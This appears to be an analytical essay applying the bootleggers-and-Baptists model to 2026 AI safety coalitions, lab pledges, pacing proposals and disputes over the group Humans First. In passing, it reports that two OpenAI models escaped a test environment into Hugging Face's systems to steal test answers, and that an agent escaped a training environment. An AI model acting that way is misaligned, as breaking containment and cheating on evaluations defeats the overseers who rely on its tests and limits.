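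Casar will have more influence in the next Congress than he had in September. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that he will again lead a caucus of more than 100 members and meet weekly with Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker of the House.

The bill's ban on systems that can modify their own functions is much closer to what the coalition agreed to than the rest of the bill is. Under one of the draft principles, AI systems must not be designed so that they can "autonomously self-improve". In FLI's poll, 76% of voters agreed with that principle, which also covers resisting shutdown and controlling weapons of mass destruction. If Sanders and Casar put this ban in a separate bill, they would need to define self-improvement but not superintelligence. Steinhauser could support such a bill without contradicting anything he said about the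 larger one. Bannon could too, if he were willing to regulate American companies before the quarantine of China was complete.

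## How do partners with other aims use a coalition's good name?

A partner can use a coalition's good name without lying to the other members or even speaking to them. The economist Bruce Yandle began to see how in 1976, when he took a job reviewing proposed regulations for the US government. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

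Yandle concluded that regulators were trying to keep their own costs down. He had previously assumed that they were trying to keep society's costs down and making mistakes. A simple rule that applies to everyone leaves less room for error and is easier to enforce, and legislators complain less when a rule protects the industries and workers in their districts. Companies and unions wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses. A well-designed regulation could give them this protection while the public thought it served only the public interest.

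His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they removed legal competition on Sundays. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle wrote that Baptists make the moral case for a rule in public, while bootleggers less visibly give politicians some of the money they expect to earn from it. Politicians need money to win elections and a reason for the rule that voters will respect, and neither group can easily provide both. After the law passes, Baptists also watch for violations, such as bars opening on Sunday, which bootleggers can hardly report to the police themselves.

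Baptists may also be satisfied with a rule's principle, while bootleggers need particular details. Yandle points out that Baptists might support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but bootleggers never would, because they would lose their customers. Comparing the rule that passed with others that would have served the moral aim equally well therefore helps to identify bootleggers.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (2014), Adam C. Smith and Yandle distinguish four forms of this cooperation. In the covert form, the bootlegger makes the moral argument itself. In the noncooperative form, the two groups push for the same rule separately. In the cooperative form, they knowingly work together, and the bootlegger often pays, whether or not the public hears about it. In the coordinated form, a politician or official brings them together.

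Yandle's earlier cases illustrate the first two. When members of Congress from oil states attacked the subsidy for corn-based ethanol in 1998, corn growers began to promote ethanol's climate benefits, and the subsidy survived. The timber company Weyerhaeuser didn't need to say anything or make a deal with environmentalists to benefit from rules protecting the northern spotted owl. The rules restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its land but kept its competitors from logging more than five million acres of federal forest. Timber prices rose, and Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings in 1992 were 81% higher than a year before.

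### The scrubber rule

The best-known case is a US rule on coal-fired power stations. From 1971, a new plant could emit up to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat from its fuel. It could meet this limit with a scrubber, a costly device that removes sulfur from the exhaust, or by burning low-sulfur coal, much of which came from the western states. In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to also require new plants to remove a percentage of the sulfur. According to Yandle, every new coal plant then had to install scrubbers, even if it burned low-sulfur coal.

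A utility that had to buy a scrubber anyway had much less reason to pay for western coal, so producers of high-sulfur coal in the East kept customers they would otherwise have lost. Those producers and most environmental groups celebrated the law. Western miners lost sales, and electricity customers paid for the scrubbers.

In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), the standard account of the case, Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that the rule could make air pollution worse in parts of the country. It applied to new plants and made them more expensive, which gave utilities a reason to keep their old, dirty plants running longer.

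The scrubber rule could leave the air dirtier than a looser rule would, even if it delayed only a small share of plant replacements. Suppose, for illustration, that an old plant emits 5 units of sulfur dioxide, a new plant burning clean coal emits 1, and a new plant with a scrubber emits 0.5. If the scrubber rule delays a fraction *d* of the replacements, average emissions are 0.5(1 − *d*) + 5*d*, which is more than 1 when *d* is above one in nine. The air would then be dirtier than under the looser rule until the old plants closed. Ackerman and Hassler wrote only a few years after the law passed, so their claim about emissions was mostly a forecast. Their account of who gained is more secure because it follows from the rule's design.

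The environmental groups still wanted cleaner air, but they had accepted a method that suited their partners, and their public support made that method look like the obvious way to clean the air. If they had asked for a limit on total emissions and left the method open, eastern coal producers would have had little reason to join them.

### A small model of vague demands

Partners can also disagree about how far to go. In a simplified example, suppose that a policy's strictness is a number, the status quo is 0, and three signers want strictness of 2, 5 and 9. Each prefers policies closer to their ideal. A signer whose ideal is *x* is at a distance of *x* from the status quo, so they gain from a policy only if it lies between 0 and 2*x*. The first signer therefore gains from any policy between 0 and 4, the second from any between 0 and 10, and the third from any between 0 and 18.

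All three can honestly sign a demand for "more than 0". But suppose the government then adopts a policy of 5:

| Signer's ideal | Distance from no policy (0) | Distance from a policy of 3 | Distance from a policy of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

The first signer has helped bring about a result that leaves them worse off than no policy would. Policy 5 is also a likely outcome, because it would beat each alternative by two votes to one if the three signers voted on every pair of policies.

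A written ceiling of 3 protects the first signer and still leaves everyone better off than under the status quo. The third signer gives up the most and may refuse, but only if a stricter policy seems possible without the first signer's name. The first signer can therefore learn how much the others need it by asking for a ceiling. Without a ceiling, if the policy will end up at either 3 or 5, the first signer gains one unit at 3 and loses one at 5, so it should sign only if 3 is more likely.

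When Sanders and Casar proposed their permanent ban, Steinhauser was in much the same position as the first signer. He could point to the declaration's two conditions as a limit on how far a ban should go when he called for something more measured.

However, a ceiling would have done nothing for clean air in 1977, because the environmental groups' problem was the design of the rule. A number for how strict a rule is doesn't specify who has to comply or how, so a coalition worried about bootleggers also has to agree on some of those details.

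### Andreessen's charge

On 6 June 2023, a week after company heads signed the extinction statement, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely feared the technology, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen thought that bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which were supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail but, he said, left them bigger.

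The accusation had some basis. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman had suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and OpenAI could afford the lawyers for that more easily than a start-up could. But Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so by the same reasoning he was a bootlegger for opposing licences. He also suggested that people who are paid to warn about AI are probably bootleggers. On that definition almost no full-time campaigner could be a Baptist, and the model would lose its useful distinction between sincere and self-interested campaigners.

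The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied the same month in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He argued mainly about the danger itself, and disputed Andreessen's view that it is a category error to expect an AI to develop goals of its own. I think the danger is the right thing to argue about. Coal producers profited from the scrubber rule, but sulfur dioxide still harmed people's lungs. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to read the rule carefully, but it doesn't show whether the risk is real.

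The model is also a poor way to identify which coalitions have been captured, because nearly every regulation makes somebody better off, and a critic who looks for a winner afterwards will find one. Yandle wrote that once someone explains the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork. They are everywhere." In the same article, he called even the European Union a bootlegger because it wanted the United States to bear more of the cost of cutting emissions. *Bootleggers & Baptists*, a 2018 working paper from George Washington University, describes the phenomenon as "universal" and finds such coalitions defending old regulations as well as demanding new ones.

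The model is more useful before a rule exists, because its predictions can then be tested. If it is right, companies will prefer rules that prescribe a technology they already use or that are harder on newcomers than on existing firms. They will resist taxes, and Yandle asks whether anyone can think of a firm that has lobbied for more of them. A company that backed a rule costing it more than its rivals would be evidence against the charge. Yandle's first article ended by observing that saloons still existed and were usually open on Sundays, so bootleggers don't always get the rules they want.

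### "Pacing the Frontier"

Since July 2026, the leading AI companies and their staff have supported several texts on slowing AI down. The first was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of these companies. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

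The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, though other counts that week were higher. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter came after two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

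The statement demands almost nothing of companies. It calls for tools that would make a slowdown possible but does not require any company to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that labs would start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. All of them could sign because the statement does not specify when or how forcefully anyone would use the tools.

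A company that is ahead might gain from a slowdown that kept all the companies in their current order. That motive doesn't explain the full list of signatories very well, because staff at companies that were behind signed too. Perhaps all the established companies would gain against outsiders, which is closer to what Andreessen alleged. The most obvious outsiders are the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed another letter that month supporting such models. Anthropic replied separately that it had never advocated banning them, but it called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. There may be good security reasons for a crackdown, but it would also protect Anthropic's product from cheaper copies.

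"Pacing the Frontier" doesn't mention open weights or distillation, so its signers haven't endorsed restrictions on either. If such restrictions later appeared among the "governance tools", the signers would have reason to ask who added them.

AI labs could also call for restraint without being cynical. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would prefer that both slowed down. Here a sincere company and a purely selfish one would both ask for a rule that binds everybody, so we can't tell from the request alone which kind of company is making it.

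When Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in an essay in September 2026, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. If investors had thought the companies were forming a profitable cartel, AI shares should have risen, as Weyerhaeuser's earnings did. Martin reports that AI shares fell that week instead. This is weak evidence against a cartel, because chipmakers would suffer from a slowdown even if the labs benefited, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to list their shares.

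### What happened when the labs had to act

Days before Amodei's essay, the state lawmakers who led the writing of three AI safety laws called on all the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The employees had asked Washington for help, but these lawmakers told the companies to begin without it. Their request was a useful test, because a company that only wanted to look responsible could wait for Washington for years.

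Amodei's essay was a partial answer. He proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, that labs in democratic countries commit to common rules, and that the United States coordinate with China. He committed Anthropic to the first proposal at once. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic. Its rivals would have to adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Yandle's model predicts this kind of rule, one that matches the practice of the company proposing it. But a company that really thought such tests were necessary would presumably also be doing them already.

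Karpf also doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and backs them with the threat of large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic, he says, would do work similar to that of its employees, perhaps for a fifth of the pay, and would eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would look more like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the company's fraud.

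The first results were mixed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

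The redactions don't reveal Anthropic's motive, because a company guarding its profits would hide the same information as one that feared speeding up a dangerous race. They also limit what the assessment can prove to outsiders, who must trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries signed, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The companies promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth, and it set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

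Besides safety, the text aims to spread the use of AI. In the version on the Dutch government's website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signers declare a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". They want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption" and encourage the "widespread adoption of these technologies". The companies sell the products to be adopted, so anyone who supports the Paris Call because of its safety promises also lends some respectability to a sales campaign. A government could still reasonably want both safety and adoption, and people do benefit from useful technology.

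Smith and Yandle would call this the coordinated form, with President Emmanuel Macron bringing the parties together. He gained a diplomatic agreement with a French company among its signers, and the companies gained a public association with safety while giving up very little. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Perhaps some of them found even these promises too demanding, though there are many other reasons to stay out of a French initiative.

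We could learn more from what the signers do after an accident. A company that reports a serious incident it could have hidden, even though the report embarrasses it or helps a competitor, has accepted some harm to keep its promise. Knowing who decides when outside testing is "appropriate" would also help, because the promise hardly restricts a company that can decide this for itself.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's answer

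Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a more ambitious proposal on 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

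Much of this could have come from the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose first theme is keeping humans in charge. But the declaration would prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met, while Altman and Brockman think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" within limits that rise over time. Two people could agree that humans must stay in control and still disagree about whether OpenAI should train its next model. If OpenAI's version becomes the usual meaning of the phrase, the coalition will have helped popularise a policy that many of its members oppose.

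The proposal leaves out most of the details a bootlegger would depend on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed, or what would happen if one didn't. It does suggest measuring perplexity. A language model first learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. At each step, it assigns a probability *p* to the word or fragment that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 predicts about as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A limit would bar labs from training a model whose perplexity was below a certain value.

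Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure and published the company's own figures a week before Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Both men had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, but they disagreed once Pachocki proposed a particular tool. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

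First, the measure misses what happens after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives Kaplan's figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

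Kaplan also argued that a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Lastly, he argued that labs that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan said there was evidence that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents. He suggested tracking loss along with a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

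Kaplan could be protecting his own company, since a limit on loss would favour labs that are better at reinforcement learning than at pretraining, and his broader measures would remove that advantage. Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two companies would gain, partly because perplexity is hard to compare between labs, as Pachocki acknowledged. We don't need to know, because people with different interests had already made the same criticisms. Pachocki's own post mentioned that perplexity ignores advances outside pretraining. Two days before Kaplan replied, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argued that such a limit would be good but weaker than other proposals, and that labs could game it. They pointed out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model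 would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary English, and so would look less advanced than it was.

### What did it cost them?

When a company says it wants to slow down, the best evidence of sincerity is a step that an insincere company would not take. An insincere company would spend $10 million if it expected $20 million worth of goodwill in return, so the step has to cost more than the goodwill is worth.

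Both companies have taken steps that may qualify. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. Pachocki's figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. On the day of the Altman–Brockman proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

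None of this is conclusive. OpenAI paused after an AI agent had escaped from a training environment, and a company unconcerned about the wider risks might also have stopped to fix that. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Anthropic would want to protect the weights from thieves anyway. A six-week delay is a real loss in a close race, but only Anthropic knows whether it could have started in November.

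Still, these steps are better evidence than the signatures, because the companies could have signed all three texts without changing any training schedule. I would find it stronger evidence if one of them supported a binding limit that stopped its own best model first, or kept to a pause after a rival ignored it.

### Why bootleggers need real Baptists

Yandle's account also doesn't explain why a company would ever need sincere campaigners if corn growers can make the case for the climate themselves. Yandle says that political success takes both moral argument and money, but one company could supply both, and his own ethanol case suggests that an insincere moral argument is sometimes enough.

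The most likely answer is that audiences discount a moral argument from someone who profits by it. The corn growers were speaking to officials who already had reasons to help them, while the AI companies are trying to convince a much more suspicious audience. Landymore, for example, began his report on Altman's fears by comparing them to a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. A union or a church can make the same argument and be believed because it doesn't sell AI. The companies' employees are somewhere in between, since they know the technology better than almost anyone but some of them may own shares.

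This gives independent campaigners more bargaining power than Andreessen's picture of naive Baptists suggests. A company that nobody trusts needs their endorsement more than they need its signature, so they can ask for specific terms before giving it. They can also check that the rules are followed, as Yandle's Baptists did after the Sunday laws passed. Altman and Brockman haven't said who would check that labs keep to their limits, and a campaign group could refuse to support any version of the proposal that leaves the checking to the labs.

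## Are the signatories being manipulated?

Unions, churches and other campaigners can bargain with AI companies in this way only if they make their own decisions. Several conservative writers and groups say that the right-wing members of the AI coalition do not decide for themselves. They say wealthy progressive donors wanted to regulate AI, knew that Republicans would ignore them, and recruited conservatives to ask for regulation instead. Critics on the left worry that progressives in the coalition are making the far right more respectable, and may be helping it gain new legal powers.

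Calling signatories "manipulated" can mean at least three things: that a sponsor hid its part in starting a group, that signers lacked information that would have changed their minds, or that they knew everything relevant and still helped bring about something they oppose. Critics often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three, but a hidden sponsor may want exactly what a group's members want, and people can read every disclosure and still misjudge a law's effects. Most of the argument has been about Humans First, the campaign group on AI, so it is the best case for testing all three.

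### The critics' case

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, made the most widely read version of the charge in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and its donors fund much AI safety work. Schachtel says those donors are Bay Area progressives whom conservatives distrust, so the movement needed "a vehicle that didn't look like it came from them". In his account, two employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, created one by founding Humans First and recruiting Joe Allen from Steve Bannon's show. Schachtel calls the group astroturf, meaning a sponsored campaign that poses as spontaneous public support.

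David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared Schachtel's argument in March 2026 and called Humans First "a censorship power play". His post drew more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, and Elon Musk shared it, calling it "troubling".

Sacks had made a broader accusation the previous autumn, when he claimed that Open Philanthropy, a major funder with roots in effective altruism, had bought a global campaign warning of "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential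 risk lowest among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. This suggests that any campaign to make Americans fear godlike AI had little effect.

The same finding also helps the critics because it gives safety advocates a reason to campaign on other people's worries. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes populist anger at AI companies as a new opportunity for these advocates. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for anyone who sincerely fears extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI.

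Together, these complaints make a better case than the word "astroturf" suggests. The argument is that advocates who can't win with their own concern adopt more popular ones, such as children's safety and data centres, and recruit the people who already speak about them. This can work without anyone being stupid or dishonest. Schachtel accepts that the fears of Bannon and Glenn Beck may be genuine. The coalition's architects, he writes, "didn't build these views. They harvested them." He thinks conservatives will regret taking part when institutions in which they have no voice write and enforce the safety standards.

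Kat Tenbarge, a journalist who covers the internet from the left, had almost the same fear about the other side. In her newsletter Spitfire News, she pointed out that any federal law the alliance won would probably take effect under Donald Trump, and that governors like Ron DeSantis of Florida could end up enforcing state laws. Democrats would help pass these laws but have little say in how officials used them. Schachtel and Tenbarge could both be right, since a law can outlast several governments.

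Tenbarge worried more about power than about respectability. Some progressives in New Jersey worried about respectability too, and before a July protest they emailed the local organiser to ask whether Humans First also stood for white nationalism, war and attacks on women's rights.

### How Humans First began

The fullest account of the group is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has also given CAIS millions of dollars. Transformer discloses this, and its article includes much that CAIS would probably find unwelcome.

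By May 2025, Allen was summing up his views on AI as "Humans First." His main concern is transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from the limits of human life, which he thinks sets human invention above God's creation. That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run CAIS, and by his account they began discussing a new group in the summer. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California that became Humans First. CAIS also gave it a start-up loan.

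The founders wanted a nonpartisan group with a left and a right wing, and members of CAIS asked around for someone to lead the right. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who later found Bernie Sanders's bill too strong, recommended Amy Kremer. He and Kremer had both organised for the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Kremer had also founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021 before the attack on the Capitol, though she took no part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing.

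Humans First launched publicly in March. Its town hall tour started in Florida and had included nine events by the midpoint. The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from 11 listed companies, including Anthropic, and from their large investors. That first project is hard to reconcile with some critics' theories that the group serves Anthropic's interests.

The nonpartisan version lasted about a month. In April, Humans First became a group of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer as chair. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she explained the change by saying that the left and right use different words and work in completely different ways. In Transformer's view, criticism from people Trump listens to, including Sacks and Marc Andreessen, also played a significant part. McCoy helped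 move the left wing into its own organisation before leaving. Allen, who didn't want to belong to either side, left because of the split. He said he was willing to pursue nonpartisanship even if it was "a pipe dream".

If Transformer is right, conservatives who called the bipartisan group a disguise helped turn it into an openly conservative one, which they then also called a disguise.

### Was the origin concealed?

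Schachtel's evidence is that Humans First's website did not name its founders, and that Zhang and Agarwal did not advertise their jobs at CAIS. An ordinary visitor in March would have read about a "nonpartisan social movement" but learned nothing about the nonprofit that set it up.

But the group's organisers admitted the connection as soon as reporters asked. Jeremy Ornstein, who spoke at a town hall in New York that month, told NBC News that CAIS had incubated Humans First and given it a loan, which the group would repay from donations. An organiser gave Tenbarge the same history when she asked where the money came from. The founders had also put their names on public incorporation papers, which Schachtel and later Fox News used to identify them.

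Humans First was an incubated organisation that disclosed too little, but the evidence doesn't show that it was a front group. Answering a journalist's question is a poor substitute for publishing the answer on the website, because most people who come to a town hall will never ask. Even so, Humans First was more open than the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose funding was hidden from groups it asked for support.

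Kremer's later answers about money have been less helpful. She told the Washington Examiner that the group had taken nothing from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, that he hadn't given to CAIS for several years, and that CAIS had already spun the group out when she joined. The group may have taken nothing from Moskovitz directly, but Open Philanthropy gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and CAIS then made the loan. It is also hard to see how the group was fully separate when she arrived, since CAIS members had been looking for someone to fill her job.

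CAIS's own reply had a similar weakness. It denied that effective altruists had used CAIS to plant a group among conservatives, and wrote that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better. Its leaders may believe that, but they had accepted the money.

By August, Humans First hadn't repaid the loan. Kremer said the group planned to repay it over the next several months but declined to say how large it was, and the group didn't answer Transformer's question about whether it had other funders. These are the most serious gaps in the group's disclosure, and Kremer is now as responsible for them as CAIS is.

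### Is the conservatism fake?

Other critics have focused on the group's conservative label. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog that investigates nonprofits, noticed that the group's website privacy policy mentioned Action Network, a platform for progressive organisers. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, took this to mean that the group was using a left-wing network to arrange its protests.

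A more ordinary explanation is that a group with a left wing and several left-wing organisers chose the software in its first months and kept it. Berrien also got the order of events wrong. He treated the group's claim to be nonpartisan as a retreat from "America First", although the claim came first, and he used NBC's March report to describe who was running the group in June.

The best evidence against the "conservative" label came from the protests on 18 July. *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) had reported plans for rallies in at least 13 places, to give a voice especially to "grassroots conservatives". Fox News then found that a Green Party chapter had organised one protest near Chicago and a Green Party candidate another, according to *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026).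 Protesters in Gilroy, California, carried signs against the immigration agency ICE, and several rallies were small.

Humans First had invited local groups to sign up and run their own events, so Green Party members could take part without any secret arrangement. But the open invitation meant that Humans First couldn't control who spoke in its name. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, defended the mixture by saying that Trump's movement had grown by converting people. That is a reasonable answer for a campaign that wants more supporters, but a reporter who meets Greens at a "conservative" rally will understandably doubt the label.

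The staff Kremer hired after April had strong ties to Trump. Barron spoke for his 2016 campaign in the media, another adviser had worked for him in the White House, and the new Texas director had signed alternate ballots certifying that he won Georgia in 2020. If their support for Trump is a pretense, they adopted it years before Humans First existed.

### What did the members know?

Bannon almost certainly understood the letter he signed for Humans First in May. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level" and restated the demand accurately. The signers compared these models to nuclear systems and aircraft, which the government already inspects.

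They could also see who else was on the list. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names Steinhauser, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who has called himself both a conservative and an effective altruist. The rest were mostly pastors and regional activists. Nobody has asked them, at least in print, whether they knew about CAIS or whether it would have mattered to them.

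Kremer's defence gives the critics some support. "I didn't even know what [effective altruism] was until a couple months ago," she told Transformer that summer, and she thought some of her team probably still didn't. She meant to show that nobody had bought her, but the remark also suggests that she went to work for a group without knowing much about the movement that had funded its lender. Conservatives who dislike effective altruism would say somebody should have told her.

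A rough test is whether members leave once they learn what the others want. She has since found out and stayed, so she passes. Allen also passes, because he knew what the people at CAIS believed before he joined them, and he left because the group turned to one party. He told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," and his years of earlier work on the subject make that believable.

Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the July protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, against a data centre planned by CoreWeave, knew much less. She learned from a journalist on the day of the protest that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. None of the protesters who talked to Transformer knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Some had problems with both parties.

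Spaziani lent her effort to a national group without knowing who led it, but she was not much troubled when she found out. She had joined to stop a data centre near her home, and Kremer's past had no bearing on that. She had also dismissed earlier emails from worried progressives. The people who sent them had more reason to feel misled, because they cared about the very thing that Humans First's publicity left out. It is not known whether they came to the protest.

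Tenbarge found a more worrying case at the New York town hall. Nearly everyone there raised a hand when asked whether they feared mass surveillance. The group was also supporting DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would require children to get a parent's permission before opening accounts with companion chatbots. To enforce such a rule, a company has to know which users are children, and Tenbarge expected that adults would have to upload identity documents to prove their age. The organisers mentioned the bill only briefly, in answer to questions.

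Tenbarge may be wrong about how companies would check ages, and some parents would accept the drawback. But the audience could not weigh it because the speakers hadn't explained it. That mostly liberal audience is a better example of misinformed supporters than anything in the attacks from the right.

### Did they work against their own aims?

Nearly every leading conservative in this coalition seems to have had their own reason to worry about AI. In June 2025, before Allen's talks with CAIS had produced anything, Salon (2025) reported on Bannon's fear of an AI apocalypse. It traced the right's hostility to AI partly to an old distrust of technology companies and partly to religious prophecy. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, when Congress considered a proposal that summer to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, the Texas state senator Angela Paxton thought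 at once of a law her legislature had just passed to protect children.

Ordinary Republicans needed little persuading either. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Catherine Bracy, a progressive, complains that the right talks about the subject better than her own side does. In *The Critics are Right*, she recalls that the most compelling argument she had heard for regulating AI came from Bannon.

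Kremer came to the issue later. A year earlier, she would have told anyone who predicted her new work to "put down the crack pipe", according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article. She has given reporters several reasons for her interest, including data-centre protests she heard about in 2024, children harmed by chatbots, and, in a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald, the "monster of social media". A person can have all of these worries at once. None of them is the fear of extinction that motivates CAIS, though by July she was also saying that the technology "could wipe us off the face of the planet", according to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*. Perhaps her new colleagues persuaded her. People who work together often persuade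 each other, and that isn't evidence of manipulation unless they told her something false.

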